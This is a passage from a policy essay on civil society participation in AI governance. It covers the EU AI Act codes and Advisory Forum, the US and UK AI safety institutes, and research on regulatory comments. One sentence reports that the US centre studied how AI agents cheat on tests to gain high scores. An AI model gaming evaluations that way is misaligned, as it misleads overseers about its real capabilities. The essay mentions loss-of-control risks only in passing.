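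The text supports part of each argument. It mentions rights, so harm to rights can be a systemic risk, but the risk must also be specific to high-impact capabilities, and people can disagree about what that means. Suppose an older and a newer model each wrongly reject 4 percent of the qualified applicants from one minority. Ten employers use the older model, while a thousand use the newer one because it is better at everything else. If each employer has 1,000 such applicants, the older model wrongly rejects 400 people and the newer one 40,000.

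A company could say that the newer model's capabilities made no difference, because the error rate stayed the same. A rights group could answer that the model reached a thousand employers only because of those capabilities. An expert in testing models could measure the 4 percent, but has no special authority to decide which reading should count. As with the definitions of risk and bias in technical standards, interpreting a phrase that looks technical here requires a value judgment.

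Van der Geest made a more practical objection, that the model providers would decide what was foreseeable. Outsiders can compare the error rates of models already on sale, but only the company can test a model before release. A rule that requires evidence of a risk before anyone has to test for it can therefore leave the risk untested for lack of evidence.

Rights groups also protested that the draft would leave the assessment to the companies that build products on top of these models. One argument for this is that a vendor of benefits software knows which claimants it will score and can count the errors in each group. However, a vendor that found a bias in the underlying model might be unable to remove it.

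Google and Microsoft used identical words to ask that assessing discrimination risks become optional, according to lobby papers obtained by Corporate Europe Observatory. The third draft of the code made it optional. The identical wording is strong evidence that the companies coordinated or copied from the same text, but it is weaker evidence that they caused the change, because any drafter could have seen the legal argument for it.

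### What the final code says

The final code requires signatories always to assess four risks: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control over the model, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Signatories must also list other possible systemic risks, taking fundamental rights into account, and then decide which of these their model poses. A company can't ignore discrimination, but it can conclude that its model poses no systemic risk of that kind and assess it no further.

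The AI Office and the Scientific Panel can question such a conclusion. A rights group with evidence of large-scale discrimination could try to persuade three members of the Panel, who can ask the chair for a hearing with outsiders. An alert would still need the votes of 31 members.

Reporters Without Borders, which defends press freedom, withdrew from the drafting of the code on 2 April 2025, before the final text appeared. It complained that the code did not safeguard the right to information and that technology companies had far too much influence over the drafting, according to Agence Europe's *Reporters Without Borders pulls out of European 'AI Code of Practice' negotiations*. The week before it withdrew, the four groups that make up the Parliament's majority had voiced concern that the rules were being weakened in favour of large technology companies, Eunews (2025) reported.

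Other groups stayed, and one representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that staying let the drafters claim civil society's approval, but leaving might lower the minimum requirements even further. In June, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) argued in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that the Commission had given a few leading American companies privileged access in the last phase.

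One late objection may have worked. On 3 July the drafters announced that they had deleted the requirement to publish information about risk management because they saw no legal basis for it in the Act. The next day the European Writers' Council (2025) and other organisations sent a letter arguing that the Act and the EU treaties did provide one. The code published on 10 July requires signatories to publish summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, a condition that gives companies a lot of discretion. Even so, the letter, written within a day, seems to have achieved more than months of voting on questions in online meetings, although others may have made the same argument in private.

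In *The EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), the rights group WITNESS, which works on video as evidence of abuses, called the code progress but said the real test was still to come. Meta, which had threatened not to sign, did not sign the final version.

### The code on AI-generated content

The second code covers the marking and labelling of AI-generated content, including deepfakes. The AI Office again began with an open consultation and a separate call for people who wanted to help draft the code, and both closed on 2 October 2025. According to ETUC, the consultation was open to citizens as well as to organisations and researchers. But people depicted in deepfakes would still have had to apply to follow the drafting.

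The form of participation seems to have changed little. Experts again led working groups, and participants commented on numbered measures. WITNESS organized its submission by those measures. It pointed out that the draft's sub-measures 1.1.2 and 1.1.3 mentioned privacy but 1.1.1, the main route to compliance, did not, and it proposed making the three consistent. The information that a marking tool attaches to a video could help someone identify the person who filmed it, which matters a great deal to a witness of police violence. WITNESS presented this danger as an inconsistency between three sub-measures, which a drafter could fix with one sentence.

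The subject probably also suited rights groups better. The Act already requires companies to mark AI-generated content, so nobody had to show that a harm was specific to the most capable models. The remaining questions were mostly about how to mark content well, and an organisation that has worked with video for years knows a lot about that.

According to the European Commission, about 190 organisations signed the second code before the legal duties took effect, compared with about two dozen for the first. This suggests wider acceptance, but it does not show that more organisations helped draft the code, because signing does not require taking part in the drafting. Many more organisations could also sign the second code, since it also applies to those that use AI to produce content.

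### The Forum's first meetings

Applications for the Forum and the Panel closed on 14 September 2025, and the Commission appointed both on 1 June 2026, according to its *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). The scientists waited as long as the stakeholders, so the delay is poor evidence that the Commission favoured either group.

The delay still hurt civil society more. In April 2026, 30 organisations, including disability, anti-racism and digital rights groups, and five researchers wrote to the head of the AI Office. They argued that without the Forum, contributing required established networks and proximity to Brussels, which many groups working with affected communities lack. Statewatch reproduces the text in *Joint letter to challenge the delay and limited transparency*. The Commission published its draft guidelines on high-risk systems on 19 May, 13 days before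 it appointed the Forum. It had also tested its plans for amending the Act in "reality checks" with a small group of mostly industry representatives, according to EDRi's *The EU AI Office must prioritise setting up the Advisory Forum* (2026).

The Forum's 174 members were chosen from more than 700 applications. About a fifth of them, 36, come from registered non-profits, according to ECNL's *Four things to know about the EU AI Act Advisory Forum* (2026). ECNL, a centre for non-profit law that is itself a member, thinks this share falls short of the balance the Act requires. Academics can also represent non-commercial interests, so the share alone doesn't show whether the Forum is balanced. If the Forum decided by simple majority, though, the 36 would need 52 other members to pass an opinion, leaving aside the permanent members, which are the EU's agencies for fundamental rights and cybersecurity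 and three standards bodies.

At its second meeting, on 16 November 2026, the Forum adopted its rules of procedure and elected two co-chairs. Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the digital rights group CDT Europe represents the non-commercial members, and Catarina Nunes Santos, chief operating officer of the Portuguese analytics company Starkdata, represents the commercial ones. Non-commercial members therefore hold half of the leadership, whatever their share of the seats.

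At the AI Act Advisory Forum's second meeting, members split into groups to discuss either AI companions (chatbots that people use for company) or AI agents. The AI Office proposed these topics, according to the European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting*. Rights groups may well have useful evidence about both, for instance from parents whose children use companions. The Panel had held a special meeting five weeks earlier on incidents in which developers lost control of models and on AI that improves itself, according to the Commission.

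Neither agenda covered the kind of software that stopped the claimant's payments. But the Commission has asked for feedback on a draft questionnaire that public bodies would use for the rights assessments under Article 27. A claimants' union does not need recognised expertise to respond, and it could propose that agencies state in the questionnaire which claimants they spoke to and what those claimants said.

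## Whose evidence counts at AI safety institutes

AI safety institutes, such as the UK's or its American counterpart at NIST, produce measurements, such as how much a model helps a novice with dangerous chemistry, whereas a consultation collects opinions about a text. Outside opinions can't change a measurement, but they can influence which harms an institute measures, how it designs its tests, and how officials interpret the results.

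| Decision | What the institute has to settle | What a contributor needs |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing harms | Which dangers deserve scarce testing time | Knowledge of who gets hurt, and a view on which harms matter most |
| Designing tests | Which tasks and scores would reveal the danger | Skill in the subject and in testing, and often access to the model |
| Interpreting results | How reliable the score is, and whether the danger is acceptable | Statistics for reliability, and a view on acceptable risk |

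The benefits claimant could tell an institute that wrongful fraud flags are worth measuring, and she could say how many are too many. She could also improve a test by describing how her caseworker used the flag, though she would need a specialist to turn her description into a scored task.

### One chemistry test from start to finish

In October 2026 Scale AI published DualChem, a test of 600 chemistry questions that it developed with the American institute. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), Scale asked which national security subject to start with, and the government chose chemistry. Experts compiled the questions, and evaluators with PhD-level training reviewed them. Scale kept the questions private because models that have already seen a test can score better than they should.

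The questions concern ordinary chemistry that someone could misuse, such as a procedure that yields either a useful material or a harmful one. Scale tested about 30 models. They typically answered half the questions correctly, and the best reached about 67 percent. The models often recognised that a question could have a dangerous use and answered it anyway. Madhu Sehwag, who led the research at Scale, had expected them to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern.

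A statistician can work out how far to trust these scores, but not when a model ought to refuse. With 600 questions, a score of 67 percent has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points, so a model that scores 65 percent is not clearly less capable.

The formula for fraud flags also applies here. Suppose one in 10,000 people who ask a certain question wants to hurt someone. If helping that person is 1,000 times as bad as turning away an honest student, the model should answer, because refusing is better only when the chance of malice is above 1 in 1,001. If helping is 100,000 times as bad, the model should refuse. Chemists can estimate how much the answer would help a poisoner, and teachers and small manufacturers know how a refusal would harm them.

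Max Fenkell of Scale told FedScoop that the government has to analyse the results and make the policy decisions. That is the right division of roles, but Meta, which builds models that such a test may cover, bought 49 percent of Scale in June 2025. Outsiders who cannot see the questions can do little to check whether Meta's stake affected the questions.

### How NIST's consortium admitted members

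In November 2023, NIST invited organisations to join its AI Safety Institute Consortium and help develop guidelines, benchmarks and test methods. In *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (2023), a notice in the government's official journal, the agency asked each organisation for a letter stating its role, expertise, and the products, data or other technical capabilities it would use. The notice mentions no fee. Members would contribute expertise, data, models or meeting space, and sign a cooperative research and development agreement, a contract for joint research between a federal laboratory and its partners. NIST would select complete letters on a first-come, first-served basis.

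The agency listed 17 fields of expertise, including AI fairness, workforce skills and "socio-technical methodologies", which cover how people and institutions use technology. A claimants' union could therefore have offered its records of appeals against automated decisions, but it would first have had to notice the call, describe itself as a source of technical capability, and find someone to review the contract.

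NIST received more than 600 letters by 15 January 2024, according to its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium FAQs* (2023). The membership list in NIST (2024) has 224 organisations, excluding a duplicate. NIST did not sort them by type, and some fit more than one category, so any count by type would be approximate.

| Type of founding member | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies, including banks, consultancies and law firms | 115 | 51% |
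| Universities and colleges | 38 | 17% |
| Groups for rights, equality, workers or people on low incomes | 12 | 5% |
| Organisations concerned mainly with the dangers of advanced AI | 8 | 4% |
| Others, such as trade associations, think tanks, hospitals and public agencies | 51 | 23% |

The 12 groups included the Electronic Privacy Information Center, the National Fair Housing Alliance, the Latino civil rights organisation UnidosUS and, as a provisional member, the technology institute of the AFL-CIO union federation. The consortium did better in this respect than NIST's first list of commenters on its risk framework, which had no civil rights groups. Another member was Benefits Data Trust, a charity that helped people claim public benefits and would have understood the claimant's problem better than most. It closed in August 2024, which shows how fragile such representation can be.

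### What became of the American institute

The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and since the president's order on "super intelligence" it has been the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In March 2026 NIST listed the center's focus areas as adoption of AI in the US economy, adoption of American AI abroad, competition with China, secure deployment, and protecting American AI from adversaries.

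The centre's current remit, set out in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, is to be the main point of contact for industry and to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The word "demonstrable" cannot explain why wrongful fraud flags are missing. Official inquiries into Australia's robodebt scheme and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal found that automated accusations had harmed people, whereas the fear that a novice will use AI to make a chemical weapon still rests mostly on tests and forecasts. A government can sensibly guard against a catastrophe before it happens, but it does so because of how serious the harm would be, not because the proof is strong.

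Non-profit groups disagree about this scope. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns on new technology, welcomed the attention to security vulnerabilities and asked legislators to give the centre enough money and authority.

The consortium had closed to new letters by June 2025. In May 2026 NIST reopened it as the NIST AI Consortium, with measurement, innovation and adoption as its aims, and said the original had brought together more than 280 organisations. The application form, which NIST updated in October, no longer lists seven of the 17 fields of expertise, including fairness, safety, socio-technical methods and the interaction between people and AI. The only new field is security vulnerabilities. A housing rights group that applied today would have to present its work on discrimination as "governance" or "testing".

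Among the six new task groups, the one on evaluation methods is probably a better opening for a civil society group than the one on "bias effects". It collects views on gaps in the field from different kinds of organisation and sector. The "bias effects" group looks relevant but isn't, because it works with an intelligence research agency on making language models reliable for intelligence analysts.

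Members also give up some freedom to speak. According to NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*, they may describe their participation only in a set paragraph, and should send op-eds to NIST for clearance. A software company loses little by keeping quiet under these rules, but publicity is often a rights group's only leverage. Individuals cannot join the consortium. In 2023 NIST promised that the consortium's work would be "open and transparent", but its 2026 invitation omits the phrase and offers the complete list of activities to members.

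Outsiders now also see fewer of the results. The Associated Press reported in November 2026 (*Staff at the US center for AI safety*, ABC News) that the centre had stopped publishing reports on the safety of certain AI systems. Two former officials said the White House had asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices. The centre had no permanent leader and a budget of $10 million, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Some critics feared that officials would soften findings to suit the technology industry, while others thought that being closer to the president might bring more money.

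Office of Senator Budd (2026) reproduces the senator's letter to two White House directors about reports that the centre had orders to stop publishing. The centre still issues draft guidance and has published an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June. But a chemist or a civil rights lawyer who wanted to dispute its findings on an American model would have no published assessment to read.

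Legislators could change this. In June 2026 a House committee advanced a bill to put the centre into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). A statute could name the harms the centre must measure and require it to publish its results, which would give rights groups a text to argue about in Congress.

### Why the UK institute dropped bias

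When the UK government launched its institute in November 2023, it promised that the institute would examine risks ranging from bias and misinformation to humanity losing control of AI. The institute did test for bias, and one test it described in early 2024 needed no security clearance. In that test, a language model recommended different careers to friends with similar interests, depending on how wealthy their parents were.

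When the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the institute in February 2025, the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech" but on the most serious risks, such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. Kyle said the institute's work would not change, and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said its focus had been on security from the start. The 2024 bias test doesn't fit either man's statement very well. eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* called the change a significant departure from the original mandate.

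Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI and society, said he was "deeply concerned", according to The Independent's *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. Kyle (2025) defended the AI Security Institute's new name in a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, writing that it better reflected the agency's focus on serious risks with security implications.

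The decision is a value judgment about scope, and it depends on what counts as "serious". Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an AI-assisted attack that kills 10,000 people, which is 10 expected deaths a year. Suppose also that faulty software wrongly stops payments to 20,000 households every year. Scientists can try to estimate both figures, but no measurement shows which danger is more serious. Elected ministers are entitled to make that choice, and they announced it openly, but they did not say that they had asked anyone affected by biased systems.

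The new scope also divides the subject of fraud oddly. The institute will study criminals who use AI to commit fraud, but not software that wrongly accuses people of it. In the same announcement, the government published an agreement with the AI company Anthropic on using AI to transform public services, where bias could do a lot of harm.

Outsiders take part mainly as partners and grant-holders. The institute works with the Home Office, the defence ministry's laboratory and the National Cyber Security Centre. In October 2024 it offered researchers grants of up to £200,000 each to study how to protect society as AI spreads through sectors such as health care and energy. In 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund for research on keeping AI systems under control. A claimants' union could plausibly have proposed a relevant project under the 2024 call, but it would probably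 have needed a university partner to write a competitive proposal.

The institute has also asked the public about values. In 2024 it surveyed people in the UK on how human a chatbot should seem. Most wanted it to disclose that it is a machine, while many were happy for it to talk like a person. Respondents needed no knowledge of AI to answer. The institute could just as easily have asked the public which harms it should measure, though the answers might have led to a different list.

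### Who writes the International AI Safety Report

At the first AI summit, held at Bletchley Park in November 2023, governments agreed to support a shared scientific assessment of advanced AI, which became the International AI Safety Report. The UK appointed Yoshua Bengio as chair, and he assembled the writers. Thirty countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD each nominated a representative to an advisory panel. In all, 96 experts contributed to the first full edition, published in January 2025, and the writers had the final say over its content.

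Civil society organisations were outside reviewers of the report, which summarises scientific papers, alongside companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. The reviewers listed as civil society included the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Mozilla Foundation, but also RAND, a research organisation that does a lot of work for the US government. Most were research or policy bodies whose staff read scientific papers as part of their jobs, so they were well suited to checking the summary. A benefits claimant's experience can reach the report only after a researcher has studied similar cases and published the results.

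The International AI Safety Report makes no policy recommendations, and it acknowledges an "evidence dilemma". Governments may adopt useless rules if they act on weak evidence, but they may leave people unprotected if they wait. The whole field therefore faces inductive risk, which is the risk of harm from wrongly accepting or rejecting a claim.

Choosing what to cover is harder to treat as a scientific question. The 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report had separate sections on bias, privacy, copyright and the environment. For the 2026 edition, published in February before the New Delhi summit, Bengio's team limited the report to "emerging risks" from the most capable models and dropped those sections. They had a good practical reason, since the field had grown too fast for one document to cover. But a reader who knows only the 2026 edition could easily conclude that scientists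 worry less about discrimination than they did a year earlier, when the editors had narrowed the report's scope.

### What civil society said about the summits

More than 100 trade unions, rights groups and campaigners signed an open letter before the Bletchley summit, calling the summit a "missed opportunity". They argued that it marginalised the workers and communities most affected by AI, who were already experiencing harms such as unfair algorithmic decisions. The UK had focused the agenda on the most advanced models, so the signatories were disputing which harms the summit should address more than any claim about those harms.

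The organisers of the Paris summit in February 2025 heard from far more people. A coalition of research institutes ran two public consultations that drew more than 11,000 contributions, and nearly 300 academics, experts and activists attended a symposium on public participation before the summit. In *Civil Society*, Bommelaer de Leusse and Noro (2025) compare civil society to the Third Estate in 1789, whose delegates represented at least 97 percent of the French population but had only one vote out of three. They note that world leaders mostly promoted their own AI industries, and that the United States and the UK refused to sign the final declaration.

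Both writers advise institutions that organised these events, so they have an interest in showing that participation matters. They don't show that any of the 11,000 contributions changed the declaration, and their complaint suggests that few governments felt bound by them. One of their proposals is for civil society groups to adopt standard methods so that their results are comparable. This would make the results easier for a safety institute to use, but standard methods take time and money.

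### Where testing really needs insiders

The institutes can defend their closed processes on the grounds that testing for dangerous capabilities requires security clearance, access to unreleased models and rare skills. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) quotes the American argument that "rigorous measurement science" is essential to understanding the technology, and reports that Google, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to let the US centre evaluate models before release, as Anthropic and OpenAI already did. This is a good argument, but its strength depends on the decision being made.

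The case for relying on a small group of technical experts is strongest for designing tests of whether AI models can help with weapons or cyberattacks. A person who writes questions about nerve agents has to know which steps a novice would get wrong, and publishing those questions would help people planning an attack as well as companies that wanted a better score. Companies would also be unlikely to give hundreds of groups access to a model before launch.

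Other tests need different skills. To find out whether a chatbot gives worse advice on benefits to people who write in poor English, an institute needs questions from people who have applied for benefits in a second language. Engineers can write the scoring code, but they would probably guess badly at what these applicants ask. The UK institute publicly released its testing software, Inspect, in 2024, so outsiders can build tests of this kind for models that are already on sale.

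Access also depends partly on how it is arranged. NIST reports that the American centre signed a research agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit that develops ways for outsiders to study data and models without receiving copies. If these methods work well enough for commercial models, a company could let a rights group test a model for discrimination before release without giving the group a copy.

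Security clearance helps less with choosing which harms to consider. Intelligence officials may know which groups are trying to obtain chemical weapons, and that should influence the choice, but it doesn't help them weigh an attack against thousands of wrongful accusations. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* reports that a June 2026 executive order nevertheless gave the National Security Agency, an intelligence agency, the power to decide which models fall under the government's voluntary review before release. The agency's staff are well placed to judge whether a model is good at hacking, but they have no particular reason to notice one that treats tenants unfairly.

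Officials have a better reason for a narrow list, since only a government body can run classified tests, while universities can study bias. The American centre can't measure everything on $10 million a year. However, universities usually get a model when everyone else does. If the institutes have early access but don't test for discrimination, and the company finds it convenient not to look, nobody outside will know about the discrimination until people have lost homes or income.

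Interpreting test results takes some specialist skill. The American centre has studied how AI agents cheat on tests, and someone who doesn't know that they do could mistake a high score gained by cheating for ability. But anybody who has seen a reliable score and knows what it means can have a view on whether it is acceptable.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that safety claims about AI still rely entirely on tests run by companies or vendors they choose. This overlooks the institutes' tests, but it is a fairly accurate description of what the American public can look up. The Associated Press contrasted this with cars, which federal researchers crash-test before publishing the data and setting safety standards. Buyers can use the results without knowing how a test dummy is built. Clearance may justify keeping the centre's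 test questions secret, but it could still publish overall results, as Scale did for DualChem while withholding the questions.

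## Do evidentiary thresholds improve decisions?

Officials defend evidentiary thresholds mainly by arguing that they produce better rules, but researchers have mostly studied which comments change a rule. An influential comment can make a rule worse, for example if a vendor's engineer persuades a regulator to drop a test that would have exposed wrongful fraud flags.

Most of the evidence comes from the United States, where agencies publish a proposed rule, take comments and explain the final version, so researchers can compare the texts. Hardly any of it concerns AI, but the rules studied, such as those on air pollution or banking, also depend on facts that the regulated companies know best.

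### Which comments change rules

Cuéllar (2005), in *Rethinking Regulatory Democracy*, analysed thousands of comments on three American rules covering financial privacy, nuclear regulation and campaign finance. He scored how sophisticated each comment was, for instance by whether the writer proposed a specific change and could tell the rule from the law behind it. Agencies accepted more suggestions from sophisticated comments, even after he allowed for differences in who sent them. Members of the public wrote much less sophisticated comments than interest groups. Yet the public's concerns were nearly always relevant to the agency's legal duties, and interest groups did not always raise the same ones.

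The financial privacy rule came from a section of the 2001 Patriot Act that encouraged banks and investigators to share information about suspected terrorists and money launderers. In an earlier draft, Cuéllar (2004) reported that over 70 percent of the comments came from individuals worried about privacy. The Treasury did not mention privacy when it explained the final rule, but it did make changes that suited banks, such as normally limiting searches to accounts from the last twelve months.

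Many of the individuals attacked the act itself, which the Treasury had no power to repeal. But the Treasury could have arranged audits to check whether investigators had proper grounds for their requests, and Cuéllar notes that it did not. A lawyer could quickly have turned the angry letters into a proposal for such audits.

*A Bias Towards Business?* (Yackee and Yackee, 2006) examined more than 30 rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. Only business commenters influenced the final rules, and their influence grew as their share of the comments rose.

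In *Rulemaking in the Shade* (2011), Wagner, Barnes and Peters studied 90 rules in which the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limited toxic air pollution from particular industries. Law students logged the contacts documented in the agency's records and classified each significant change as weakening or strengthening the rule. Before the EPA published a proposal, it averaged 84 informal contacts per rule with industry and 0.7 with public interest groups. Industry then sent 81 percent of the formal comments. The EPA made about 13 significant changes per rule, 83 percent of which weakened the rule.

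These figures should be treated with some caution because Wagner and colleagues assumed that industry had asked for every change that weakened a rule, and they could not measure how important each change was. The students often disagreed about how to classify changes. Their agreement score on changes that favoured public interest groups was 0.36, far below the benchmark of 0.75. A weaker rule is also not always worse, since the EPA may have proposed some requirements that no factory could meet, or started with a strict draft because it expected pressure.

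Haeder and Yackee (2015), in *Influence and the Administrative Process*, studied more than 1,500 regulations that the White House budget office reviewed. They found that a rule was more likely to change when only business groups lobbied, but not when only public interest groups did.

### Large numbers and large datasets

Mass comment campaigns have much less effect. Political scientists who studied 1,049 campaigns across 22 EPA rulemakings between 2012 and 2017 found that the agency cited campaigns less often than other comments. Its final rules generally did not match what commenters had asked for, especially when the requests came from campaigns. The researchers attribute the campaigns' weaker influence to their letters containing little that the law requires the agency to consider.

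Marcum and Paine (2026), in *How Many Comments is a Lot?*, make the same legal point. Both had to answer comments as federal officials, and they warn that a high total can hide the few comments that would help improve a rule.

Comment totals can also be wrong. Until September 2026, anyone who attached a file to a comment on Regulations.gov could claim it represented up to 999,999 people, and the site added that number to the public count. In *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, Marcum and Haddad (2026) describe a test in which they raised one count from 310 to over a million within a day. Reporters had cited 500,000 comments on a proposed rule about government grants, but the true figure was about 164,000.

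None of this justifies ignoring the arguments in a campaign letter. An article from the Center for Progressive Reform, an American think tank, points out that individuals typically give detailed reasons, and that companies pay professionals to draft their comments too. In the UK copyright consultation, by contrast, officials counted template responses, and ministers eventually dropped the option that most respondents opposed.

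Carpenter, Dagonel and colleagues (2024), in *Inequality in Agency Rulemaking*, collected all 264,709 comments on rules under the Dodd-Frank Act, which tightened American financial regulation after the 2008 crisis. They measured an organisation's success by counting words in ten-word phrases that appeared in both its comment and the final document but not in the proposal. Each legal citation in a comment was associated with about 14 more of these words, and every ten technical terms with about one more word. Organisations with more members were no more successful.

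Copied phrases are an imperfect measure of a commenter's success because American agencies publish a long explanation with each final rule, where officials may repeat a commenter's words to reject the argument. A match is good evidence that officials paid attention to the comment, but weaker evidence that they agreed with it.

In *Who Gets a Seat at the Table?*, Guseva, Hutton and colleagues (2026) used language models to analyse more than 81,000 comments and 5,600 meetings on 453 rules proposed by the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets. Small investors sent most of the comments, while institutions sent detailed ones and met officials. Outcomes depended on who the participants were and how sophisticated they were, not on how many took part.

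### Why evidence is hard to separate from money

The organisations that send evidence also tend to have money, lawyers and regular contact with officials. Any of these could explain their success.

Non-profits that commented on the Dodd-Frank rules had average assets of about $98 million, against $9 million for those that did not. Richer companies also wrote more technical comments. Carpenter and colleagues estimated that this accounted for much of the link between a company's wealth and its success, while campaign donations and lobbying spending did not seem to matter much. But they do not think the assumptions needed to treat this as proof of cause are justified. They also cite a study of thousands of comments to the Securities and Exchange Commission that found no relationship between an organisation's resources and its success.

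Regular contact with officials also matters. When the Federal Reserve wrote its rule on debit card fees, officials met individually with several large banks but no small ones. They then rejected the small banks' proposal for a separate fee schedule. The small banks are unlikely to have lacked technical knowledge about their own fees.

Officials may also read and answer technical arguments more carefully than accounts of a community's experience because they fear losing in court. Holm and Goodwin (2025) explain in *Beyond Notice-and-Comment* that judges generally hold agencies responsible for ignoring technical arguments or the balance between competing interests, but not for ignoring accounts of a community's experience.

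Commenters also ask for different things. *When Will They Listen?*, a study of rules with large economic effects, reports that agencies made changes on 42 percent of the issues that commenters raised. Requests to clarify wording succeeded more than half the time, but requests to change policy succeeded much less often. Deleting a requirement is also legally safer than adding one, because people can complain that an addition took them by surprise. A company that wants a duty removed is therefore making an easier request than a rights group that wants a new one.

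An invented example shows how badly these differences can mislead. Suppose officials receive 200 comments, 100 with data and 100 without. Organisations with lawyers sent 80 of the comments with data and 20 of those without. Officials ignore the data and accept 45 percent of requests from organisations with lawyers and 10 percent of requests from everyone else.

| | From organisations with lawyers | From everyone else | Accepted |
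|---|---|---|---|
| Comments with data | 80 | 20 | 38% |
| Comments without data | 20 | 80 | 17% |

Comments with data succeed more than twice as often as those without, but the data did not cause the higher success rate. Researchers can control for other differences between commenters by comparing organisations of the same type, as Cuéllar and Carpenter did, but only if somebody has recorded those differences. Nobody reliably records informal meetings, such as lunches.

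### What a threshold loses

Even if evidence persuades officials, a threshold might make their decisions worse. Suppose 100 comments on the benefits software each make one factual claim, and 60 of the claims are true. If officials consider only comments that cite a document, they might keep 30 true claims and 10 false ones. The share of true claims rises from 60 to 75 percent, but officials lose 30 true claims. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much work it would have taken to check all the claims and, because of inductive risk, on how much harm the lost claims could have prevented.

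Studies of influence cannot include a count of the 30 lost claims, because nobody checked whether the ignored commenters were right. Two famous case studies give some idea of what such claims can contain.

Brian Wynne, the sociologist who criticised Collins and Evans, interviewed sheep farmers in Cumbria, in north-west England, after the 1986 Chernobyl accident. Rain had carried radioactive caesium onto their hills. The government banned the sale of their sheep and said the ban would last about three weeks, but some farms remained under restrictions until 2012. Scientists had relied on knowledge of caesium in clay soils, which trap it, but the hills have acid, peaty soils, where plants keep taking it up.

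The farmers knew little about soil chemistry but a lot about how their sheep lived. When scientists fenced sheep into plots to test whether spreading a clay mineral would reduce contamination, farmers warned that hill sheep do badly in enclosures, which would spoil the results. According to Wynne, the scientists later abandoned the experiment without acknowledging the criticism. The farmers got a proper hearing mainly because a sociologist came to interview them, after they had already lost sales because of the advice.

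In *Impure Science* (1996), the sociologist Steven Epstein described how American AIDS activists changed drug trials. Researchers wanted trials in which some patients received a placebo and nobody took other medicines. Patients knew that people facing death would not comply, and that some were sharing their pills with others in the same trial so that everyone got at least some of the drug. A trial designed to be rigorous could therefore produce unreliable data.

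The activists, many of them from the group ACT UP, won a hearing by demonstrating outside the government agencies that approved and tested the drugs, and by studying virology and statistics until they could argue with researchers in technical terms. By the early 1990s they had seats on committees that planned the trials. Some statisticians already agreed with them that trials should more closely resemble ordinary treatment.

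Epstein's case supports both sides of the argument about thresholds. Patients contributed a fact they had learned from living with the disease, which the researchers lacked. But learning the science made the activists better at proposing trials that would still give reliable answers. Many had also pressed for quick approval of drugs that raised the number of immune cells in the blood, but some began to ask for stricter testing after a large trial in 1993 found that early treatment with the drug AZT raised the count without helping patients live longer.

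Few groups could repeat what the AIDS activists did, because many of the leading activists were well educated and lived in cities with research hospitals. Epstein also observed that those who learned the science grew apart from other activists. The claimant would have to study statistics while trying to get her rent money back.

Researchers also write more often about outsiders who were right than about outsiders who were wrong. AIDS patients, for example, were wrong about dextran sulfate, a drug they smuggled in that turned out to be useless as a pill because the body barely absorbs it. The two cases show that thresholds can exclude important facts, but not how often this happens.

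### How well experts judge facts

Experts help with factual questions. An EPA official quoted by Wagner and colleagues said that without early help from industry the agency would write "ridiculous" rules, because officials didn't fully understand what they were regulating. The official was also justifying a close relationship with those companies, but the point is plausible, since someone who has never run a chemical plant will probably misjudge what its filters can do.

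Forecasts are a cleaner test because everyone answers the same question and the outcome eventually becomes known. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) that specialists predicted political events hardly better than well-read non-specialists. Experts have done somewhat better at forecasting AI.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts, including his own, with 18 months of results. The public and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts came closer but were still too slow. Company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. The research group Epoch AI reached a kinder verdict on forecasts for 2025, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*

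| Forecast | Who made it | Predicted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, at the end of 2025 | Median in Epoch AI's review | 40% | 40.7% |
| Score on OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, at the end of 2025 | Median in Epoch AI's review | 60% | 72.6% |
| Score on FrontierMath at the end of 2026 | Todd | 32% | 94% by September |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $90 billion | $100 billion by July |
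| Year in which AI solves a famous open mathematics problem | Median AI researcher, in a survey of over 1,000 | About 2054 | 2026 |

These results support asking experts before the public how fast AI will improve, but not treating the experts' answer as settled. Almost everyone underestimated progress, so a regulator who averaged a hundred expert submissions would have done the same. A regulator who planned for AI to solve famous mathematics problems in the 2050s would have been almost three decades late.

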